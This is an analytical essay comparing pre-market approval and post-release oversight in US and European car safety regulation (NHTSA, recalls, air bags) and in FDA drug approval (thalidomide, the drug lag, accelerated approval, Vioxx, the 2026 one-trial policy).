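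Crash researchers looked for ways to protect people even if drivers went on making mistakes. Hugh De Haven, an engineer who had survived an air crash as a trainee pilot, studied people who had lived through falls from great heights. He concluded in 1942 that the body can survive enormous forces if something spreads them out. In the 1950s his group at Cornell University collected injury reports from car crashes. Many people had died because a door burst open and threw them out, or because the steering column struck the driver's chest. Researchers called the occupant's impact with the car the second collision, and engineers could make it less deadly.

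The lawyer Ralph Nader brought the argument to the public in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), which accused carmakers of neglecting known protections in favour of styling. His best-known example was the rear suspension of the Chevrolet Corvair, though a government study later found that the car handled no worse than its competitors. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate Nader, and its president had to apologise at a Senate hearing in 1966. Congress unanimously passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act later that year.

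The act created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress authorised it to set safety standards for all new vehicles, and expected it to make companies develop protections they would not otherwise have developed. Standards had to be practicable and objective, and cost was secondary. Congress also let the agency oversee recalls of defective cars, "almost as an afterthought", as Mashaw and Harfst put it.

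### Self-certification and recall

An American safety standard usually specifies a test and a required result, such as the maximum force allowed on a dummy's chest when a car hits a barrier. NHTSA publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues the final rule, which companies can challenge in court before it takes effect. The manufacturer then decides whether a new model complies, labels it as compliant and starts selling it, without any authority examining the car first.

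NHTSA buys some cars after they go on sale and tests them. A maker whose car fails must recall it and may have to pay a penalty. Safety Research & Strategies' *With Rosekind Gone, NHTSA Retreats* gives a small example from 2017, when the agency fined a Texas trailer maker $110,000, partly for certifying trailers that did not meet the standards.

Recalls also address dangerous faults that no standard covers. NHTSA receives more than 45,000 complaints each year, and makers must send it quarterly data on deaths, injuries and warranty claims. It investigates when it suspects a defect. Courts decided in the 1970s that the agency can establish a defect by showing more than a trivial number of failures in a safety-related part, even if nobody knows the cause and nobody has been hurt. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five days and repair the cars for free. Owners bring in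 about three-quarters of recalled vehicles.

A recall can only correct a car that is worse than it should be. In the 1980s NHTSA tried to make General Motors recall a line of cars, claiming that their rear wheels locked too early under braking. The agency lost because the cars were no worse than comparable models. The court held that if the whole industry's brakes were inadequate, NHTSA needed to write a standard.

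### Approval before sale in Europe

European countries require approval before a new model can be sold. The maker submits the model to a national authority, a testing body runs or witnesses the required tests, and the authority issues a type approval valid throughout the European Union. The authority also checks that the factory can keep building cars that match the approved one. The procedure resembles aircraft certification but involves far less analysis of what might fail.

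Approval before sale is less reliable when manufacturers can cheat the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only during it. The company deceived authorities in Europe and in the United States, which does require approval before sale for emissions. After the fraud became public in 2015, the EU strengthened its checks on cars already on the market.

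*Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence on whether the two systems produce different levels of safety. It used crash records from each region to model an occupant's risk of serious injury or death, then applied both models to the same set of crashes. Comparing national death rates instead would have mixed the effects of the cars with those of the roads and drivers.

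| Set of crashes | Risk in US-standard cars | Risk in EU-standard cars |
|---|---|---|
| American front and side crashes | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| European front and side crashes | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| American rollovers | 7.1% | 12.8% |
| European rollovers | 6.7% | 10.3% |

The uncertainty is large. For American front and side crashes, the 95 percent interval runs from a 5.1-percentage-point advantage for European cars to a 2.7-point advantage for American cars. The study also cannot separate the effect of the legal rules from the effects of crash-test ratings that influence buyers, or of differences in what buyers choose. FIA Region I's *Top European safety groups warn against lowering standards with U.S. vehicle imports* cites a European advantage of 33 percent in front and side crashes, but the rollover result favors American cars. If approval before sale made cars safer in general, European cars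 should do better in both kinds of crash. The mixed result suggests that what the tests cover matters more than whether an authority or the maker declares that the car has passed.

### How much safer, and why

Road deaths per mile driven in the United States have fallen by about 80 percent since 1966. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts 2025 deaths at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

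The standard estimate of how many lives safer vehicles saved comes from Kahane (2015), *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, which draws on four decades of NHTSA evaluations. For each technology, the agency had typically compared deaths in cars built just before and just after makers introduced it. Kahane used these results to work backwards from actual deaths to the number there would have been without the technologies. Suppose 381 belted drivers died in head-on crashes in cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns. Air bags cut such deaths by 25.3 percent, so without them there would have been 510. Belts cut them by 42 percent, so without belts also there would have been 879. The steering columns cut them by 12.1 percent, so without any of the three there would have been 1,000, which means the technologies together saved 619 lives.

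Repeating this for every kind of crash and every year from 1960 to 2012 gives a total of 613,501 lives saved. These technologies contributed most:

| Technology | Lives saved, 1960–2012 |
|---|---|
| Seat belts | 329,715 |
| Energy-absorbing steering assemblies | 79,989 |
| Front air bags | 42,856 |
| Stronger door locks | 42,135 |
| Safer instrument panels and padding for the head | 34,477 |
| Side-impact protection | 32,288 |

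Kahane calls the total hypothetical. It assumes people would have driven the same way if deaths had kept climbing, but the public might have demanded lower speed limits or stricter licensing.

NHTSA's research also supports two very different descriptions of how much vehicles mattered. Kahane estimates that an average vehicle in 2012 was 56 percent less deadly for its occupants than one from the late 1950s, given the same driver, roads and mileage. Mashaw and Harfst calculate that about 73 percent of the fall in the occupant death rate since 1966 would have happened without any of the technology. Both can be right because the first figure is based on dividing death rates and the second on subtracting them. The occupant rate, which leaves out pedestrians and motorcyclists, fell from about 4.6 deaths per 100 million miles to 0.82 in 2012. Without the technology, it would have fallen to about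 1.9. Other causes therefore cut the rate by a factor of about 2.4, and better-equipped vehicles cut the remaining rate by a factor of about 2.3. Subtraction makes the vehicles look less important because the other causes' reduction is measured from the original, higher rate.

Those other causes include safer roads, less drunk driving, better care for injured people, and a shift towards lower-risk urban and commuter driving. Kahane's model does not estimate how much each of them contributed. It also does not separate design from behaviour for seat belts, the largest item on the list, which work only when people wear them. Only about 14 percent of Americans wore belts in 1983. States then began to require them, and the yearly number of lives saved by all the technologies rose from 4,835 in 1984 to more than 11,000 in 1988.

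It is also hard to say how much credit the standards deserve. Mashaw and Harfst point out that NHTSA linked 18 life-saving car technologies to its standards, and that carmakers had introduced all of them before the agency required them. Fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when the rules took effect. In most cases, then, companies tried a technology in some models and a standard later extended it to the rest.

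### From standards to recalls

NHTSA issued most of its important standards before 1974. Mashaw and Harfst calculate that seven standards from that period, including the one for seat belts and air bags, account for about 90 percent of the lives that standards saved in 2012. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped making major rules and was concentrating on recalls.

*The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) argues that American law made standards hard to issue and recalls easy. NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence from actual use that a technology was practicable, but the agency was trying to require it because few carmakers were using it.

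Truck brakes illustrate the problem. In the early 1970s NHTSA set a stopping distance for heavy trucks that in practice required antilock brakes. In 1978 a court blocked the requirement until the agency had better evidence that the brakes were reliable on the road. American makers then stopped developing them, and one company's output fell from about 180,000 units a year to about 500. NHTSA got its evidence from Europe and Australia, where operators had put 2.4 million units into service by 1991. It required antilock brakes again in 1995 and in 2009 adopted a stopping distance close to the one it had proposed in 1971.

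Recalls met no such resistance. The agency won its main cases, Congress repeatedly strengthened its powers, and the agency did not have to show that a recall was worth the cost. Manufacturers recalled about 162 million vehicles and pieces of equipment from 1966 to 1985, and 641 million over the next thirty years.

Mashaw and Harfst think the shift from standards to recalls led to more deaths, because defects cause so few crashes. In a 2008 survey for Congress, investigators attributed only 2.4 percent of crashes to the condition of the vehicle, which includes worn tyres and poor maintenance as well as defects. A good standard can protect people in crashes caused by drivers, which are far more common. Recalls cost roughly $4 billion a year, and *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?* (McDonald 2009) says nobody, including NHTSA, knows whether the benefits justify the cost. One statistical study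 found that recalling a model reduced its accidents by about 10 percent, but critics doubt that it ruled out other explanations.

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese disputes that NHTSA retreated from rulemaking. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in 2013, he said that the agency had kept issuing many rules and that recalls had not increased after its defeats in court. He agreed that its output had fallen, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in its first decade to 19 in the next. Mashaw and Harfst reply that a count of rules is a poor measure of their effect, since the later ones mostly required what makers were already doing. Their argument is more convincing than his for the 1970s and 1980s, but it is weaker for recent rules, whose benefits take decades to appear as old cars leave the road. For example, electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop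 a skid, saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of vehicles had it.

Recalls are also popular because, as with false approvals, people can identify the victims. Congress sometimes orders standards for similar reasons. It required NHTSA to write a rule on rear visibility after hearing testimony from parents whose children had been killed by reversing cars. The agency estimated that the necessary cameras would cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life saved, compared with the $6.1 million at which it normally valued a life.

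### Air bags

The longest fight over a standard was about protection that works without any action by the occupant. NHTSA proposed requiring such protection in 1969, with air bags in mind. In 1972 a court rejected most of the rule because the test dummy's specifications were not objective enough. The decision left carmakers the option of installing a device that stopped a car from starting until its occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers hated the device, and in 1974 Congress banned NHTSA from requiring it.

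The government issued a new rule in 1977. The Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981, and the Supreme Court overturned the cancellation in 1983 because the agency had not explained why it could not simply require air bags. Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole then ordered automatic protection from the 1987 model year, but promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seat-belt laws. Carmakers lobbied for such laws to escape the rule. Safety groups did too, but wanted the laws worded so that they would not count toward the two-thirds. Many states passed laws, the requirement survived, and carmakers discovered that customers wanted air bags. In 1991 Congress required air bags in all new cars by the 1998 model year.

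Early air bags opened with great force because their makers had designed them to stop an unbelted man of average size in a severe crash. Even in a minor collision, they could kill a child leaning forward, a baby in a rear-facing seat or a short woman sitting close to the wheel. By 2008 front air bags had killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, most of them children.

NHTSA and the industry corrected the problem in steps. They told parents to put children in the back seat. In 1997 the agency changed its test so that makers could fit less powerful air bags. In 2000 it issued a rule for advanced air bags, which makers had to test with dummies representing children and small women. All new vehicles had them by the 2007 model year. By then, air bags had saved far more people than they had killed.

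Industry engineers had warned since around 1970 that an inflating airbag could injure a child close to it. A regulator that required tests with child-sized dummies before general release would probably have found the problem before any children died.

The later defect in air bags made by the Japanese company Takata was much harder to find by testing new cars. Takata inflated its bags with ammonium nitrate, which deteriorates after years of heat and humidity and can then explode, throwing metal fragments at the occupants. These explosions have killed at least 28 people in the United States. Honda began the first recall in 2008, and the recalls eventually covered tens of millions of American vehicles. European authorities had approved cars with the same kind of inflator.

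Only long use or a good ageing test could reveal the fault in Takata's airbag inflators, and the company had given carmakers falsified test data. In 2017 it agreed to plead guilty to fraud and pay $1 billion in criminal penalties. Recall was essential because no standard covered the problem, but it was slow because owners had to bring in each car for repair. Many kept driving with inflators that became more dangerous every year.

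### What the delay cost

A simple calculation shows roughly how many lives were lost because of the air-bag dispute. Delaying a technology by one year delays its spread through the nation's cars by one year. Over time, the number of lives lost is about the number the technology saves in a year when nearly every car has it. In 2012, more than nine in ten cars and light trucks had front air bags. NHTSA officially estimates that they directly saved 2,213 people that year, and Kahane's broader method gives 2,930. The agency had hoped to require automatic protection in the mid-1970s, but air bags became common in new cars only in the early 1990s. At those rates, a 15-year delay comes to between 33,000 and 44,000 lives lost.

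The true figure could be higher, because few people wore seat belts in the 1970s and air bags could have saved more lives. It could also be lower, because children often rode unbelted in the front seat and the powerful early air bags would have killed more of them.

Slow adoption of seat-belt laws probably led to even more deaths. The Australian state of Victoria made wearing belts compulsory in 1970, but no American state did so until 1984. Over the next four years, the number of lives belts saved annually rose by about 6,500, so the delay plausibly led to tens of thousands of deaths. Most American cars already had belts, and Americans could learn from Victoria's results, so the delay was mainly political.

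The years before 1966 are harder to judge. Kahane estimates that safety technologies prevented about 10 percent of occupant deaths in 1978, when most cars had the protections required since 1968 but few people wore belts. Roughly 30,000 to 40,000 occupants died each year in the 1960s. At that rate, introducing the same protections ten years earlier might have saved some 30,000 to 40,000 people in total.

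A regulator in 1900 could not have written those rules, because nobody had yet studied enough crashes to know how people died in them. By the mid-1950s, the Cornell researchers had evidence of the dangers posed by doors and steering columns, and Ford was selling cars designed to reduce them. Stability control was not practical until sensors and computers became cheap. Releasing cars first made much of this learning possible, but most of the avoidable deaths came after researchers had found the problem and companies knew of a remedy.

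The same choice still arises. In 2026 NHTSA postponed its deadline for automatic emergency braking on new cars by two years. It had expected the standard to prevent 362 deaths a year once fully in effect. At that rate, the delay could lead to up to about 700 more deaths, though fewer if carmakers meet the standard early.

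## Medicines: proof before sale and the price of delay

A drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, whereas an American carmaker can sell a new model without anyone's approval. Medicines are the best-known case of pre-market approval, and people who want governments to approve AI systems before release often use them as a model. Congress built the system in two steps, in 1938 and 1962, each time after a disaster.

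### Elixir Sulfanilamide and thalidomide

In 1937 sulfanilamide was a valuable new treatment for bacterial infections, but it came only as a tablet or powder. The S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent. The company checked the mixture's taste, smell and appearance but not whether it was poisonous. The mixture destroyed people's kidneys and killed more than 100, about a third of them children. No law had required a safety test. The FDA could seize the remaining bottles only because Massengill had called the product an elixir, which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

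The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. The FDA had 60 days to object, which it could extend to 180, and if it did nothing the company could start selling.

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, where many women took it for nausea in pregnancy. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the FDA a month earlier. She thought the evidence of safety was thin. Each time she told Merrell that its application was incomplete, the 60-day review period restarted. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in long-term users, and she asked Merrell to show that the drug was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors, but she still withheld approval. That November, doctors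 abroad linked thalidomide to babies born with shortened or missing limbs. It harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

West Germany had about 5,000 of these cases in roughly four years of sales. The United States had more than four times as many births, so even one year of similar use could have harmed thousands of American babies. Kelsey did not know about the limb defects when she held up the application. She prevented the harm because Merrell had the burden of proof and because the delay gave doctors in other countries time to discover the danger. Americans therefore learned of it from the drug's sale abroad, where most of the victims lived.

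Kelsey had stopped thalidomide under the existing law, which made the case for a new one less obvious. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs that did little good. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, doubts that Congress would have acted without thalidomide. Merrell had alarmed the public by giving the drug to American doctors for loosely supervised experiments. The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the deadline for the FDA's decision, and let the agency halt or change trials on people.

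### Trials as a staged release

Companies now test a new drug on animals, then on people in three phases. In Phase I, researchers give it to 20–100 people, usually healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In Phase II, they give it to up to several hundred patients and look for signs that it works. In Phase III, they randomly assign between several hundred and about 3,000 patients to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, and compare the results. The company or the FDA can stop the testing after any phase. About nine in ten drugs that enter Phase I never reach the market.

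This staged release can still miss harms that would affect many people. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers a particular harm, the rule of three indicates only that the risk is probably below one in 1,000. The table shows the chance that a trial of this size would produce at least one case, and how many people the drug would harm if a million then took it.

| True risk | Chance of at least one case among 3,000 people | Cases among a million users |
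|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost certain | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10 |

These figures are optimistic, because in most trials many of the 3,000 people take a placebo. They also hold only if doctors would recognise a single case as caused by the drug, which is reasonable for a strange and sudden illness but not for a heart attack. Suppose 1 percent of the patients would have a heart attack during the trial anyway, and the drug raises this to 1.5 percent. With 1,500 people in each group, researchers would expect about 15 heart attacks in the placebo group and 22 or 23 in the drug group. They would find a statistically significant difference less than a quarter of the time, yet the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks per million users. A short trial also misses any harm that takes years to develop.

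### The drug lag

Critics soon argued that the 1962 amendments did more harm than good. Peltzman, an economist, made the most influential attempt to measure this. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year as medicines from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the law, Peltzman related the number of new drugs before 1962 to prescription sales, spending on doctors, and the number of drugs already developed. He projected this relationship forward to get about 41 new drugs a year, and attributed the entire shortfall of 25 a year to the amendments.

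Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have worked. If useless drugs had often fooled doctors before 1962, doctors would have learned from experience and sales of those drugs would have fallen. Sales of drugs approved under the stricter law would have held up better. Peltzman compared drugs' market shares and prices one year and four years after launch, and found little difference between drugs introduced before and after the law changed. He estimated that each year's new drugs before 1962 had been worth about $43 million more to buyers in their first year than they paid, while purchases of useless drugs had wasted only $0.4 million. After adding later years, he put the net loss from the amendments at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

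One weakness is that the number of new drugs had already dropped from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman attributes that drop to market conditions, and his model predicts a recovery that never came, but he had only 15 yearly observations to estimate it. A comparison with Britain gives him some support. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as British companies in 1960 and 1961, but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971. Economists who later compared the two countries found that research had become less productive in Britain too, so regulation probably explains only part of the American decline.

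Peltzman's assumption that doctors learn a drug's value by prescribing it is harder to defend. Many patients get better without treatment and others die despite good treatment, so an individual doctor may see too few cases to tell whether a drug works. In the 1980s, doctors commonly gave encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often preceded sudden death. Doctors did not notice that the drugs were causing extra deaths. When researchers ran a randomised trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

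Expert reviews also found more useless drugs than Peltzman's sales figures would suggest. The National Academy of Sciences examined drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many of those were combinations of older drugs, whereas Peltzman studied new compounds. But when he checked new compounds against the American Medical Association's evaluations, he also found that, by a deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 from 1960 to 1962 were ineffective or no better than cheaper drugs, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. He considered the difference too uncertain to rely on, and calculated that even these drugs had wasted far less money than the missing ones would have been worth.

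Peltzman left the amendments' effect on safety out of this calculation, so it doesn't count the benefit of preventing another thalidomide. The amendments also make companies produce evidence that they might otherwise never collect. A company that tests a drug already selling well risks learning that it doesn't work, and rivals with similar drugs can learn from the result without paying for the trial. When a trial is required before sale, the company has to run one, and doctors everywhere can use the findings for decades.

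Peltzman's dollar figure is therefore unreliable, but the delay was real. The clinical pharmacologist William Wardell called it the drug lag, after finding in the early 1970s that many useful drugs reached British patients years before they reached Americans. He argued that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. British doctors had prescribed it since 1970, but by the mid-1970s they had found that it damaged some patients' eyes and caused dangerous scarring in the abdomens of others, and its maker withdrew it from general use. American patients escaped those injuries, but they waited years for safer drugs of the same type, which prevent deaths after a heart attack.

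Much of the lag came from slow paperwork rather than strict standards. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. Typical review times fell from more than two years to about one, and most new drugs now reach American patients before European ones.

### How strict should a trial be?

People with AIDS had strong reason to object to waiting. On 11 October 1988, more than 1,000 protesters from ACT UP, an activist group founded the year before, surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. They wanted faster approval, an end to trials that gave dying people a placebo, and access to experimental drugs for patients who could not join a trial. In the main trial of AZT, the first AIDS drug, 19 of the 137 patients on placebo died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. Activists could cite the placebo deaths as the harm of withholding treatment, but the comparison also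 gave the FDA evidence clear enough to approve the drug within months.

The activists argued, in essence, that a standard suitable for a mild illness may be wrong for a fatal one. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated how much the standard should vary. The usual rule limits the chance of approving a useless drug to 2.5 percent in each trial, whatever the disease. The paper looked instead for the rule that would do the least expected harm to patients.

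Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in a working paper with the same title. A false approval exposes patients to side effects without any benefit. They rate this harm at 0.07 per patient, an average for harm from medical treatment in the United States, on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (death). A false rejection leaves patients with the disease, so the harm depends on how severe the disease is under existing treatments. Pancreatic cancer is rated 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They also assume that half of all drugs tested work.

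A trial yields a score, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its margin of random error. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and a useful one scores d, which grows with the size of the trial. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a cut-off, λ. Raising λ slightly prevents some false approvals but causes some false rejections. At the best cut-off the two effects cancel out, which gives

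c₁ × φ(λ) = c₂ × φ(λ − d)

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of a false approval and a false rejection, and φ is the height of the bell curve. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

λ = d/2 − log(c₂/c₁)/d

If a false rejection and a false approval do equal harm, the cut-off for approval lies halfway between the expected scores of a useless drug and a useful one. For pancreatic cancer, a false rejection does about ten times as much harm as a false approval. The gap between the two expected scores, d, is about 2.8, so the cut-off drops from 1.4 to about 0.6, which a useless drug would exceed by chance about 28 percent of the time. For prostate cancer, a false rejection does slightly less harm than a false approval and d is about 4.3, so the cut-off rises slightly above the halfway point to 2.25, which a useless drug would exceed only 1.2 percent of the time.

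The model also determines the size of the trial. A larger trial makes both errors less likely, but it exposes more people to a drug that may not work and delays its release if it does.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best limit on false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
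| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The published version gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. In a pancreatic cancer trial of the size shown, a regulator using the usual 2.5 percent limit would reject about 19 percent of useful drugs, compared with about 1 percent under the looser limit. By the model's own estimates of harm, the looser limit reduces the expected harm from wrong decisions by about four-fifths.

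*A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the free-market foundation FEE, cites the calculation to argue that the FDA is far too conservative. The best limit is looser than 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases that Montazerhodjat and Lo examined. But the five with a stricter best limit include the three diseases with the most patients: chronic lung disease, diabetes and chronic kidney disease.

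The results also depend heavily on the assumption that half of all drugs work. If 60 percent of pancreatic cancer drugs worked, the best limit would rise to 51.2 percent, so the regulator would approve about half of the useless ones. If only 10 percent worked, the formula would give a limit of roughly 9 percent for a trial of the same size. Most pancreatic cancer drugs have failed in trials, so 10 percent may be closer to the truth. The model also leaves out money wasted on useless drugs and patients who take one instead of something better. Its most reliable conclusion, that the limit should vary with the disease, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

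### Accelerated approval

In 1992, the FDA responded to the activists by accepting a different kind of evidence rather than a looser statistical limit. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease after showing that it improves a substitute measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict longer or better life. The company must also run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails.

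Approving a drug on a substitute measure works very well when the measure is a good one. In 2001 the FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia because it restored patients' blood counts. US death rates from the disease later fell, and Swedish patients regained an almost normal life expectancy.

A poor substitute measure can mislead doctors and patients, as it did with AZT. The drug raised the number of immune cells in people who had HIV but no symptoms, and doctors expected it to extend their lives. In 1993 a large European trial found that starting the drug early did not help them live longer. Some of the activists who had fought for early access then changed their position. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which had grown out of ACT UP, asked the FDA not to rush the approval of the drug saquinavir, because patients needed to know whether such drugs worked and how to use them. But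 the FDA gave saquinavir accelerated approval in 1995. Combinations that included drugs of the same kind soon cut AIDS deaths sharply, so waiting in this case could have led to many more deaths.

Companies have often been slow to supply the later proof. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still lacked a completed confirmatory trial, and that about a third of these had passed their original deadlines. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) followed 46 approved uses of cancer drugs for more than five years. Only 20 had been shown in confirmatory trials to help patients live longer or better. The FDA had nevertheless converted 29 to regular approval, often because the drug had improved another substitute measure. Companies had withdrawn ten, and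 seven remained unresolved.

A drug may stay on sale for years after a trial shows that it doesn't work. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth, but a trial of about 1,700 women showed in 2019 that it did not. The company contested the decision to withdraw it, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022 Congress made withdrawal easier and let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Withdrawal is hardest once patients and doctors depend on a drug, so it makes sense to secure the trial while the company still needs the FDA's approval.

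Many drugs now reach patients through regular approvals based on substitute measures, which don't carry accelerated approval's automatic duty to confirm the benefit later. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a study in the medical journal *JAMA* of cancer drug approvals over two decades. Most were regular approvals that extended a drug to new uses based on a substitute measure.

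### Harm discovered after approval

Since trials miss rare and slow harms, the FDA continues to collect evidence once a drug is on sale. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010* (Downing et al., 2017) tracked 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years. The FDA took significant safety action on 71 of them, or 32 percent. There were three withdrawals, 61 new label warnings of the most serious kind, and 59 public safety alerts. The first action typically came 4.2 years after approval. The rate of these actions was about twice as high for drugs with accelerated approval and for drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision.

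A drug can have a serious side effect and still do much more good than harm, so a new warning does not mean the original approval was a mistake. Only three of the 222 drugs were withdrawn, which suggests that regulators rarely approved a drug that was too unsafe to sell. But doctors prescribed many of these drugs for years without knowing about an important risk.

Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck began selling in 1999, is the best-known example. It was gentler on the stomach than older arthritis drugs. In 2000 Merck reported a trial of about 8,000 patients, half of whom had taken Vioxx and half an older painkiller, naproxen. There were 20 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and four in the naproxen group. Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, and since nobody in the trial had taken a placebo, the results could not rule this out. The FDA and Merck did not add the finding to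 the label until April 2002.

The answer came from a trial that Merck had designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel. This time, Merck compared the drug with a placebo. Forty-six of the 1,287 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, as did 26 of the 1,299 taking the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after more than 80 million people worldwide had taken it. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it extends results from limited groups of patients to millions of others, but the harm would be very large even if the true number were a fraction of the estimate.

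Doctors' reports of side effects could not have settled the question, because heart attacks are common in older people with arthritis and no doctor could tell which ones Vioxx had caused. Such reports work much better for harms that are rare and distinctive. In April 2021, American authorities paused Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine after six women developed an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets. About 6.8 million doses had been given, and no trial of ordinary size could have found a risk that small, but doctors recognised it within weeks.

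The Vioxx case was more a failure to learn after release than a failure of approval. Merck had a strong warning within a year of launch, and a placebo trial to check it could have given an answer well before 2004. The FDA could not order one. In 2007, Congress gave the agency the power to require safety studies and label changes after approval, and told it to build a system that searches insurance and medical records for signs of harm. Researchers can use such records to compare people who took a drug with similar people who didn't, which they need to do to tell whether the drug raises the risk of a common illness such as a heart attack.

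### From two trials to one

For decades the FDA normally wanted two successful Phase III trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and its head of vaccines and biological drugs, Vinay Prasad, announced that one would be enough by default if other evidence supported it, such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from related drugs. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, argue that this will get drugs to patients sooner and save companies $30 million to $150 million for each trial they avoid. They say a badly designed trial can mislead even if a company repeats it, and that reviewers can examine a single trial more closely. The FDA can still demand a second trial when it is unclear how a drug works or when the first measured only a surrogate for the benefit to patients.

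Prasad and Makary concede that a useless drug is much less likely to pass two trials by luck than one. The chance is 2.5 percent for one trial and 0.06 percent for two. But they argue that this matters mainly when companies test substances that are unlikely to work, and that modern biology has made such tests less common.

The value of a second trial depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, and each trial passes 90 percent of useful drugs and 2.5 percent of useless ones. If only 100 of the drugs work, a one-trial rule approves 90 useful drugs and about 22 useless ones, so one approval in five is a mistake. Requiring a second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs and loses nine useful ones. If 500 of the drugs work, a second trial removes about 12 useless drugs but loses 45 useful ones. A second trial is therefore well worth requiring in fields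 where most drugs fail, but may do more harm than good where most succeed. This favours setting the number of trials by field, or by the strength of the earlier evidence, rather than applying one rule to all drugs.

In January 2026 the FDA also made it easier to count earlier evidence formally by issuing draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine what researchers knew before a trial with the trial's results. In the post *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), a statistician who wrote about the guidance for *JAMA* with two colleagues welcomes the agency's decision to treat such knowledge as information rather than personal belief. The main advantage, in the statistician's view, is that everyone can see what the researchers assumed.

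The one-trial policy may change less than its announcement implied. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66 percent of the new drugs the agency's main drug centre approved in 2024 already relied on one trial. Kristen Hege, a former cancer-drug executive, told BioSpace she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, thought one-trial approvals might not rise much but that companies would gain bargaining power, because the FDA would now have to explain why it wanted a second trial.

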